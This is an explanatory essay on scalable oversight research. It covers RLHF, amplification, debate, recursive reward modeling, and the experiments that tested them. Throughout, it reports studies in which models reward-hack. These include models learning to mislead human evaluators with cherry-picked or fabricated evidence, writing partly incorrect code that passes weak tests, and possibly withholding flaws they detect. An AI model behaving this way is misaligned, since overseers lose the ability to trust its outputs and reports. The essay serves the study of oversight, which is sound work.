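# Why scalable oversight has been slow to move from proposals to training methods

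## What problem were these methods meant to solve, and what would count as success?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise an AI system on tasks its supervisor cannot reliably judge without help. Its main aim is to produce a usable training signal for such tasks. Its three best-known methods date from 2018. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to AI assistants. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. In recursive reward modeling, assistants trained on easier tasks help people evaluate harder ones. These methods are needed because of the way developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

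### Training on judgments

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word. At that point, it may continue a question instead of answering it. To turn it into an assistant, they need some measure of which answers are good, and for most requests nobody can write that measure down as a formula. But people can often tell which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those comparisons to train the model.

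Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that came closer to the goal. A neural network called the reward model then learned to predict their choices. It gives each clip a total score r, and training adjusts the scores until the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B comes out as close as possible to

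exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

People are equally likely to prefer either of two clips with equal scores, and they prefer a clip that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Meanwhile, the agent learned to maximize the predicted score through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error so that it collects more reward. With about an hour of human time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behavior for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

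*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the same recipe to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to customers. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked alternative outputs. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model against it. The contractors preferred the outputs of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. RLHF has since become one of several stages of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the reward in RLHF a proxy at best, which is why developers have to restrain the optimization.

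### When the reader cannot spot the errors

Suppose a town council wants a hundred-page report on whether to replace its water mains, and a developer wants to train a model to write such reports. A reader has an hour to choose between two drafts. One includes a warning that the leakage records are patchy and gives a wide range for the cost. The other confidently gives a single figure based on a survey that never took place, cited in a footnote on page 61. The reader checks the summary, skims the tables and picks the confident draft because it seems clearer.

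One such mistake would do little harm. Random mistakes tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, but these don't, because they all favor drafts whose errors are hard to see. A reward model fitted to the reader's choices will score confident fabrication above honest uncertainty, and reinforcement learning will move the language model toward whatever scores well. Collecting more comparisons from similar readers only makes the reward model more closely match their judgments, including their failure to notice these errors. A better reader would help, if one exists and has time to make the comparisons.

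Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the intended task. It requires no intent to deceive. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues illustrated it with an imaginary cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and might therefore close its eyes. They listed several causes, including Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

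Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for the effect in real readers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Recruited readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers (depending on the reward model) and 14 points more of the programs, but the share that was correct barely rose. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41% before training to 65% after. The question-answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence.

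The correct answers came from people who had worked without the time limits, so a patient reader could have caught these errors. The experiment is direct evidence about checking that takes too long, but only indirect evidence about checking that nobody can do. Still, the gap between what AI can do and what people can check should widen. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike, one of the developers of RLHF, illustrates this with a graph in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can tackle rises with AI progress, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not. He expects RLHF to start failing where the lines cross.

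### Two other sources of reward

Developers can run the same kind of training with an AI model supplying the judgments instead of humans, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They can also replace judgments with a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the output, for example against a known answer or a test suite.

An AI judge is cheap and can grade almost anything. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it a natural path for developers to use each generation of models as the judge for training the next. The judge is then weaker than the model it grades, which brings back the problem with the water report. When the team trained a model on mathematics problents using a weaker AI judge with no added protections, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then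 fell. The team could see the fall because the problems had known answers. Without known answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy peaked, and so does not know when to stop training.

Verifiable rewards, now a standard part of post-training alongside RLHF, remove the human evaluator whom a model could learn to persuade. But they require something that can be checked, such as the final answer to an equation, and a hundred-page report has no such answer. Kenton and colleagues also mention summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as tasks without ground truth. Models can hack automatic checks too. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem earned the reward, and the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed the tests its human evaluators came up with.

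### How the term changed its meaning

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed scalable oversight among its five research problems in 2016, but defined it more modestly than the term now suggests. In the paper's version, the designer can evaluate the system's behavior, but it is impractical to do so often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away candy wrappers but set aside a stray phone. Asking people in the office whether they have lost anything would show whether the robot got this right, but they wouldn't want to be asked after every cleaning. The paper suggested training agents that see their true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, starting with experiments in which the reward appears in a random 10% of them.

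By that standard, RLHF was itself a successful scalable oversight method. Christiano and colleagues gave human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions, and said this reduced the human effort of oversight enough to make it practical.

The 2018 proposals were more ambitious. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks into three levels: those a person can demonstrate, those a person can only judge (the backflip again), and those a person cannot judge without help. One of their examples of an answer too long to show a judge in full was a 100-page summary of the effectiveness of quantitative easing, the purchase of bonds by central banks. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, distinguished tasks whose training signal comes from an algorithm from those whose signal comes from people.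 They also set apart tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, for which they saw no general method. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wanted techniques that would keep working on agents with superhuman performance. Their approach relied on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior.

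By 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues) was using the term to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, though it still cited the 2016 paper for the term. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 conference paper, leaves people out of its definition and describes scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones.

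The older meaning still has defenders. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, argued in a 2024 essay, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, that the central case is an AI system taking a great many actions, any one of which people could understand given enough time. A method then succeeds if it gives better oversight per hour of human time. This seems right for much present-day work, such as reviewing code for hidden flaws. It also makes progress easier to measure, because a researcher can run a slow, thorough check on a sample of cases and see whether the quicker method agrees. That comparison becomes impossible once nobody can carry out the thorough check. The working definition given at the start, tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided, covers lack of time as well as lack of ability.

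### What would count as success

Bowman and colleagues set the most demanding standard for success. They recommend a kind of experiment called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts supervise a model with whatever help the method provides, and experts check the result only at the end. A method would succeed if it worked on the first attempt and people had good enough reason to trust it without the experts. Leike and colleagues add that training with the method should have no drawback in cost or performance, because otherwise developers will have a reason to skip it.

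In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) reduces the problem to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement is true, for which the supervisor has no answer key. There are two general approaches. Scalable oversight improves the supervisor's evaluation, while weak-to-strong generalization leaves the evaluation unchanged and relies on the model to "just generalize correctly" from imperfect supervision, as Hase puts it in the lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*.

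No method has met the full standard, so it is more useful to ask how far each one has come. The claim that a method works can mean quite different things:

| Stage | What supports the method | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposal | An argument that it should work | Whether anyone can make it run |
| Toy demonstration | A working version on a small artificial task | Whether it carries over to real questions in ordinary language |
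| Trial with human judges | People reach more accurate verdicts with its help | Whether it is affordable at the scale of training |
| Trial with AI judges | A weaker model reaches more accurate verdicts, over many more cases | Whether the verdicts stay accurate once a model trains to win them |
| Training experiment on a capable model | The trained model improves, as measured against known answers | Whether it helps where there are no known answers, and at what cost |
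| Production use | A developer relies on it in training or labeling for a released model | How much of the model's quality comes from it |

The step from trials to training is probably the hardest. In a trial, the judge hears whatever arguments the advisers happen to produce. Training pushes the advisers toward arguments that win, including those that win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. A good result in a trial is encouraging, but it does not show that the method will work in training.

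Methods can skip stages or go through them in a different order. Amplification and debate each came with a toy demonstration when they were proposed in 2018, while recursive reward modeling was only a written proposal. RLHF provides a rough comparison for speed. It went from Atari games in June 2017 to a commercial language model by March 2022, but its problem was easier because people could still judge most of the outputs.

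### Timeline

- 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*
- 2017: RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots
- 2018: debate (May), amplification (October), recursive reward modeling (November)
- 2020: debates between people on physics questions, at OpenAI
- 2021: Cotra's sandwiching proposal
- 2022: RLHF on GPT-3 (March); RLAIF, by Bai and colleagues; short debates between people, by Parrish and colleagues; the first sandwiching experiment (November)
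- 2023: longer debates between people, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023); weak-to-strong generalization, by Burns and colleagues; Radhakrishnan's trained debaters
- 2024: trials of debate between language models, by Khan and colleagues and at Google DeepMind; trained debaters, by Arnesen and colleagues; OpenAI's bug-finding critic
- 2025: *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*
- 2026: studies of AI critics and debate by Gould, Elasky, Wells and their colleagues; *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August)

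As of late 2026, the three proposals are eight years old. Which parts of them have been used to train deployed models, and what has delayed the rest?

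## How were amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling supposed to work?

Researchers at OpenAI published the amplification and debate proposals, and a team at DeepMind published recursive reward modeling. All three use AI to help the supervisor, but the AI does a different job in each.

An example shows how the three methods differ. Suppose an AI system has drafted a town council's annual budget, which has 4,096 lines and a total of $80 million. Each line is based on a document, such as a contract or a payroll record. Line 2,731 lists the cost of a bridge repair as $200,000, but the signed contract is for $2 million, so the true total is $81.8 million. A councillor can check a line against its document in five minutes, but checking every line would take her more than 340 hours.

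### Amplification

With amplification, the councillor never reads the whole budget. She asks what lines 1 to 2,048 should add up to according to the documents, asks the same about lines 2,049 to 4,096, and adds the two answers. Copies of an AI model answer both questions. At first no model can do this, so Christiano and colleagues proposed to build one from the bottom up, by repeating a loop:

1. A person takes a question and splits it into smaller ones.
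2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that combined answer directly, without any splitting.
5. The improved model takes over the role of assistant, and the loop starts again.

The amplification paper calls the person H and the model X, and writes Amplify^H(X) for the team they form. At first X answers at random, so the team can only do what H can do alone. The councillor reads the contract behind a single line and reports the amount, and X learns to do the same. Next she asks X about two neighboring lines and adds the results, and X learns to handle pairs. They move on to blocks of four lines, then eight. After twelve doublings, X can total the whole budget. It answers $81.8 million, so the councillor knows that the printed total is wrong.

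In each round, the team only has to be slightly better than the model alone. Training then transfers this advantage to the model, which makes the next team better too. If all goes well, the final model approximates the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H, without anyone ever assembling that team. The model doesn't have to work the way the team did and may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

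AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by a similar loop. It used its current network to search for better moves, then trained the network to predict what the search had found. But the rules of Go determine who won, while amplification has no outside standard for a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

Asking a person to do this millions of times would cost too much, so a second model, H', learns to imitate the person's splitting and combining. It then produces most of the training examples in her place.

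Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small computing tasks. In place of a person they used a hard-coded algorithm, which they called on as rarely as they could:

| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after dozens of repeats of the same shuffle? | Find where half the shuffles take it, then do the same again from there | 7,000 |
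| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition, then find the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster containing a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps apart are two points in a network? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
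| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | Split the pattern into two narrower ones and add their totals | 10,000 |

The last of these is a smaller version of the budget problem, with 64 entries instead of 4,096. The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. That ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification required tens of thousands of examples of splitting questions and combining answers, plus about twice as much computation per question. The model trained with amplification received correct answers only to the simplest questions, such as the value of a single entry.

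So the training loop can be stable even though the model's targets keep changing. The experiments did not test whether people can split real questions into smaller ones, as their designers pointed out. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explained that using people as the source of the training signal would have introduced complications and that the company planned to try it later.

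The amplification paper gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Assistants split these questions further, for example by looking up what comparable projects cost. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how much risk to accept, and Christiano and colleagues hoped that the model would learn these along with the facts. They also argued that the splitting need not be efficient. If ten copies of the model working together do 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from them.

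Errors are a bigger worry than inefficiency. If the assistant misreads one line in a thousand, it will misread about four of the budget's 4,096 lines on average, and the chance that it misreads none is less than 2%. A mild version of this problem appeared in the toy tasks, where the team's accuracy at each level of splitting was slightly below the model's accuracy one level down, because each answer depended on several others.

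### Debate

In the debate method proposed by Irving and colleagues, the councillor is the judge. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and both debaters are trained to win. They choose their own answers, which may be the same. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

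Suppose Alice says that the printed total of $80 million is correct, and Bob says it is too low. Alice must say what each half of the budget adds up to, and her two figures must sum to $80 million. Since the true total is $81.8 million, at least one of them is false. If she sticks to the printed figures, the false one is the total for the second half, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in two and give a figure for each part, Bob again points to the false one, and after twelve rounds they are arguing about line 2,731 alone. The councillor opens the contract for that line and declares Bob the winner, having checked twelve additions and one document. If Alice had given the true total, Bob would have had no false figure to point to, so honesty was her best strategy.

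Everything the two sides in a debate could say forms a tree, with objections branching off from claims and replies branching off from objections. A debate follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, since either of them would have taken a better branch if there had been one. They compare this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a professional's move is good but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals, which is evidence about who played better.

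A debate may need a few statements before the judge can trust its outcome. In one of their examples, Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the third statement would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. The debate should end when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Alice also isn't allowed to drop Alaska and propose Hawaii halfway through, because a short debate can settle the question only if switching arguments counts as admitting defeat.

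Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, they hoped, both players would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

#### The analogy with complexity theory

To show how hard a question a limited judge might be able to settle, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They modeled the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Such a program can handle long questions, but it cannot check every possibility when the number of possibilities doubles with each added symbol.

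A program that must run quickly can solve the problems in a class called P, such as putting a list of names in order. With an adviser that has unlimited computing power and proposes solutions, it can solve the problems in the class NP. The adviser may lie, so the program accepts only solutions it can check. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. In AI training, the counterpart is RLHF, in which a model proposes answers and a person checks them.

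One adviser is not always enough. To prove that a budget contains an error, an adviser only has to point to the line. No single line can prove that a budget is free of errors. A second adviser with every reason to find an error helps here, because the judge can learn something from the failure to produce one. Write q for the question, x for Alice's statement, y for Bob's reply and H for the judge's verdict. Alice wins a debate of two statements if

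∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, if there is some x for which the judge sides with her whatever y Bob chooses. Every further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it takes. PSPACE contains both P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

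For example, suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many prime numbers there are below 2^100. That range contains more than 10^30 numbers, too many for the judge to check. But Alice and Bob can keep halving the range, as in the budget example, and after a hundred rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

Amplification reaches the same class in theory, because PSPACE also covers problems that a computer can solve by splitting them repeatedly, to a polynomial depth. The main difference is that in amplification a person, or a model imitating one, picks the smaller questions, while in debate the opponent picks them. That gives debate an advantage when people wouldn't know what to ask, as when Bob knows that the bridge repair deserves a look and the councillor doesn't.

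Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy. Their theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes. An honest debater can easily add up 4,096 budget lines, but in other problems the honest side would need exponentially many steps to work out the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced versions of the game in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. These versions can also handle AI systems that behave partly at random, a problem the 2018 paper left open.

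#### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They first trained it to recognize digits from random selections of nonzero pixels, which make up the pen strokes. Then two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

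| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's win rate, liar commits to one wrong digit | Honest player's win rate, liar need not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

In the version with a commitment, the honest player had to beat all nine wrong digits for every image. Debate still made the judge far more accurate. Without the commitment, any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and much of the benefit disappeared. This fits the theory, since a short debate can only settle a claim that doesn't change during the debate.

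The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let players reveal only pixels that were part of a pen stroke. If blank pixels had been allowed, an honest player could have proved that a 5 was not an 8 by revealing one where an 8 would have a stroke.

The test was easier than a real debate in two ways. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, whereas a debater using words can make things up. The players also chose each pixel by search instead of learning to debate. They tried 10,000 continuations per move on the judge itself, so the experiment approximated perfect play without showing that training would lead to it.

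The researchers also built a website where people could play a similar game in words. Two debaters saw a photo of a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to a judge who hadn't seen the photo. In informal games, they found lying extremely difficult because an honest player could press for details until the liar's story became inconsistent.

### Recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling is RLHF with an assistant for the human evaluator. People first train an agent, A₁, on a task they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps them judge the work of a second agent, A₂, on a harder task. Their judgments train a reward model, and the reward model trains A₂. A₂ can then help them judge A₃, and so on.

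For the budget, A₁ learns to compare lines with contracts and flag any that don't match. The councillor can check a flag in five minutes, so ordinary RLHF is enough to train it. A₂ learns to draft the budget. When A₁ flags line 2,731 in a draft, the councillor looks at the contract and marks the draft down. After many such judgments, the reward model gives low scores to drafts that understate costs, and A₂ learns not to write them. Once its budgets are reliable, A₂ can help her judge a third agent that writes ten-year financial plans.

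The checks have to cover everything that matters. If A₁ only compares budget lines with contracts, it will pass a draft that leaves out a contract, and A₂ may learn to make budgets look cheaper by omitting costs. Leike and colleagues suggested using agents for this too, with one proposing a list of checks and another looking for gaps in it.

The main example of recursive reward modeling in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgment would take far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. The paper also compares the method to a company in which managers only have to evaluate the people who report to them, with help from other teams. If everyone is competent, the company can do work that no single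 person in it could do or even evaluate quickly.

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. With imitation, the person and her assistants must be able to produce a good answer together before the model can learn it, whereas with reward modeling they only have to recognize one. A₂ may therefore find ways of drafting budgets that none of them would have thought of, but it may also find ways of fooling them.

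The paper has no experiment on the recursion itself. It does list five challenges that could stop reward modeling from scaling to harder tasks:

- Amount of feedback. People may be unable to afford enough judgments to make the reward model accurate.
- Feedback distribution. The reward model must also score situations that it never met in training.
- Reward hacking. Besides exploiting errors in the reward model, the agent may interfere with the process that computes the reward. In an Atari experiment that the paper reproduces, an agent trained against a fixed reward model kept raising its predicted score while its real score collapsed.
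- Unacceptable outcomes. Some mistakes are too costly to make even once, so the agent has to learn about them without trying them.
- Reward-result gap. Even with a correct reward model, training may produce an agent that does something else.

Leike and colleagues listed ten possible remedies for these problems. They called reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. One possible remedy is to keep collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that people can correct the reward model when the agent finds a loophole.

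Recursion also lets errors accumulate. If A₁ misses certain kinds of false entries, A₂ can learn to produce them, which would make it a poor assistant for judging A₃. Leike and colleagues left open whether training could dampen such errors, for example by using several assistants or training some to look for the others' mistakes. If it could, they argued, one could show by induction that the whole series of agents is safe, because each step would preserve what the previous one established.

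### What the methods assume

Recursive reward modeling and, to some extent, debate assume that evaluation is easier than generation. Amplification by imitation relies little on this assumption, since the model copies answers that the person and her assistants have already produced. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, made the fullest case for the assumption. One of his examples is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where a paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet two committees judging the same papers agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the conference rejects most papers, and two committees that rejected most papers at random would also agree more often than not. Leike also gave counterexamples. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine,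 and work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

The budget has the same problem. The councillor may need up to 340 hours to find a false figure that took a second to type, so for her, unaided evaluation is clearly not easier than generation. Recursive reward modeling relies on the narrower claim that a person with AI help has the advantage over an equally capable AI system producing the work. Debate partly relies on it too. The claim is plausible when the helper can point to a contract, but much less obvious when the helper has the same blind spots as the system that drafted the work.

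All three methods need hard questions to break into parts that people can check. According to OpenAI's announcement, a person must be able to divide a given piece of the task into clear smaller components and do the smallest pieces herself. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early formal study, noted a parallel in debate, which eventually narrows to a claim that is easy to verify. Recursive reward modeling requires less, since people only have to divide up the evaluation, not the task.

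Budgets suit this assumption because they are sums. But suppose the councillor doubts the budget's forecast of next year's tax income. The forecast may depend on dozens of weak signs about local employers and house prices, and no single document settles it. Irving and colleagues suggested that one debater could summarize all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but they weren't sure this would work when the evidence doesn't combine in a simple way. They also worried about arguments that depend on concepts the judge doesn't understand. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reported that his team at Anthropic had not made much progress on such "hard fuzzy tasks", although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025.

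Finally, training has to find the honest strategy. This assumption matters most for debate, because a game that favors honesty between perfect players might not favor it between the imperfect players that training produces. Irving and colleagues could only hope that near-perfect debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not set out to mislead. They also described how training could cycle. Once both debaters become honest, they no longer encounter lies and forget how to expose them, so one debater can start lying again and win for a while. Debate can also fail because of the judge, who might, for example, refuse to give up a false belief that one debater has flattered.

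Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, distinguishes the claim that the system has become good at the debate game from the claim that being good at it makes the system mostly honest. The first claim requires some guarantee that training has explored enough of the possible strategies. The second depends on the central claim of the 2018 debate proposal, but researchers have since constructed false arguments that an honest debater cannot refute.

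## What came of splitting tasks up and training critics?

The 2018 amplification experiments left open whether people can split up questions asked in ordinary language. Ought, a nonprofit research group, tried to find out by using people in every role. Its researchers used the term "factored cognition" for solving a hard problem through many small pieces of work, done by people who each see only a fraction of the problem.

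### Ought's experiments with people

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, drawn from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. Most used reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. A participant saw one small question at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or pass parts of it on to others. Ought (2018) reported that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the participants finished only a few. The team thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

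In a second trial, people worked on programming puzzles in a relay, each spending ten minutes on a puzzle and leaving notes for the next person. They solved four of the 40 puzzles in 281 attempts. But 15 of the puzzles got at most 40 minutes of work in total, and some participants couldn't have solved them alone either, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to splitting up the work.

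In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers. Ought explained in *What we do and why* (2019) that splitting any interesting task took an enormous tree of smaller questions. And if an expert or an ordinary AI model can already produce a good answer, people only need a way to check it.

In the new experiments, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question such as what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the critic's whole review. Two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, had read all of it. The judge could ask up to six questions, but the experts gave competing answers to those too, so another judge had to choose between them in the same way. Neither expert could misquote the review.

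One of these trees grew to 42 smaller questions and occupied 22 people for more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, which made the game much more like debate. The team had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies were tricks that suited only this game. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. Models weren't ready to replace people either. A system built on GPT-2, an early language model, answered about 30% of compound questions correctly by splitting them up and searching the web for the parts.

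The last round used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert made a true or false claim about a review and supported it with smaller claims and quotes, and a second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. Ought (2020) analyzed 49 such arguments. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance, while the full method classified 69% of the claims correctly. However, the team chose the cutoffs for passing a step after seeing the data, and three other settings it reported gave 55% to 67%. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. Even with the cutoffs that gave 69%, the method accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims.

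Some of the errors came directly from splitting the task. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats" as insults. Other parts of the review suggested that they were older, but the second expert couldn't find a short quote that made this clear. Mistakes also added up because every step had to pass. The arguments had 4.2 steps on average, so if judges were right about each step of a true claim 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, they would reject more than a third of true claims.

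Ought ended these experiments and turned to building Elicit, a research assistant. The team had found choosing a good test task about as hard as choosing a good method. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether they needed a simpler task or splitting tasks up didn't work. A product gave them users with real questions and quicker feedback. Elicit first helped people make forecasts and later moved to literature reviews, where researchers most wanted help, according to Ought's *Elicit* page. Elicit is now an independent company.

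### Summarizing whole books

OpenAI put splitting into the training of a language model. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could take in only a few pages at a time, so the team arranged the work as a tree:

1. A simple program cuts the book into short passages.
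2. The model summarizes each passage, with the summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The program joins neighboring summaries into a new text, which the model summarizes in turn.
4. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

Labelers wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries for RLHF. They judged each summary only against the text directly beneath it in the tree, either a passage of the book or a set of lower-level summaries, so they never had to read the book. Each example would have cost over 50 times as much to collect from people who had read it. But labelers can't tell when a lower-level summary misstates the book, so they will reward the model for repeating the error.

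For the final test, labelers did read the books. These were 40 popular titles from 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. The labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and just over 15% scored a 5, ratings that human summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries were still far worse than those written by people. Its summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work on any single step, as one would expect if errors accumulate from step to step.

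Wu and colleagues traced some errors to splitting the task. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Other losses are harder to fix, such as when a novel builds up resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. Many of the summaries read like lists of events. In a summary of Barack Obama's memoir, one version of the model, trained only by imitation, abruptly introduced a woman called Laura who had breast cancer, then moved on to Middle East policy.

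More training at the higher levels of the summary tree didn't help much. A model trained on only the first dozen or so passages of each book, plus one summary combining the summaries of those passages, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

This was probably the closest anyone had come to amplification on a real task, but it left out two of the hardest parts. A program did all the splitting, which is easy for a book but hard for most questions. The team also never trained a single model to summarize a whole book directly, the step that was supposed to make the next round of amplification stronger.

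### Critics for human evaluators

Recursive reward modeling begins with an assistant that helps people judge. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built one at OpenAI by training a model to imitate human-written critiques. Labelers looked for flaws in short summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model. The summaries came from the model, from people doing their best, and from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

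| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Labelers found some flaw in the model's own summaries | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's own summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that the summary's writer accepted as valid | 73% | 71% |

Overall, labelers found about 50% more flaws with help. The last row shows that they mostly didn't accept bad suggestions, which was a risk when they saw eight at a time. Still, most of the additional flaws were minor, and the task took people about ten minutes at most. The experiment shows that a critic can make readers more thorough, but it is weaker evidence about whether a critic helps with texts they couldn't have judged alone.

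The more worrying result concerned flaws that the model could detect but not describe. An assistant that could tell the town budget was wrong, but couldn't point to line 2,731, would be little use to the councillor. To test for this gap, the researchers had the model write two summaries and picked the better one in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw, and the second used its written critiques, after a person had checked whether they were valid and how serious the flaws were. If the first method picks better summaries, the model is responding to something it hasn't put into words.

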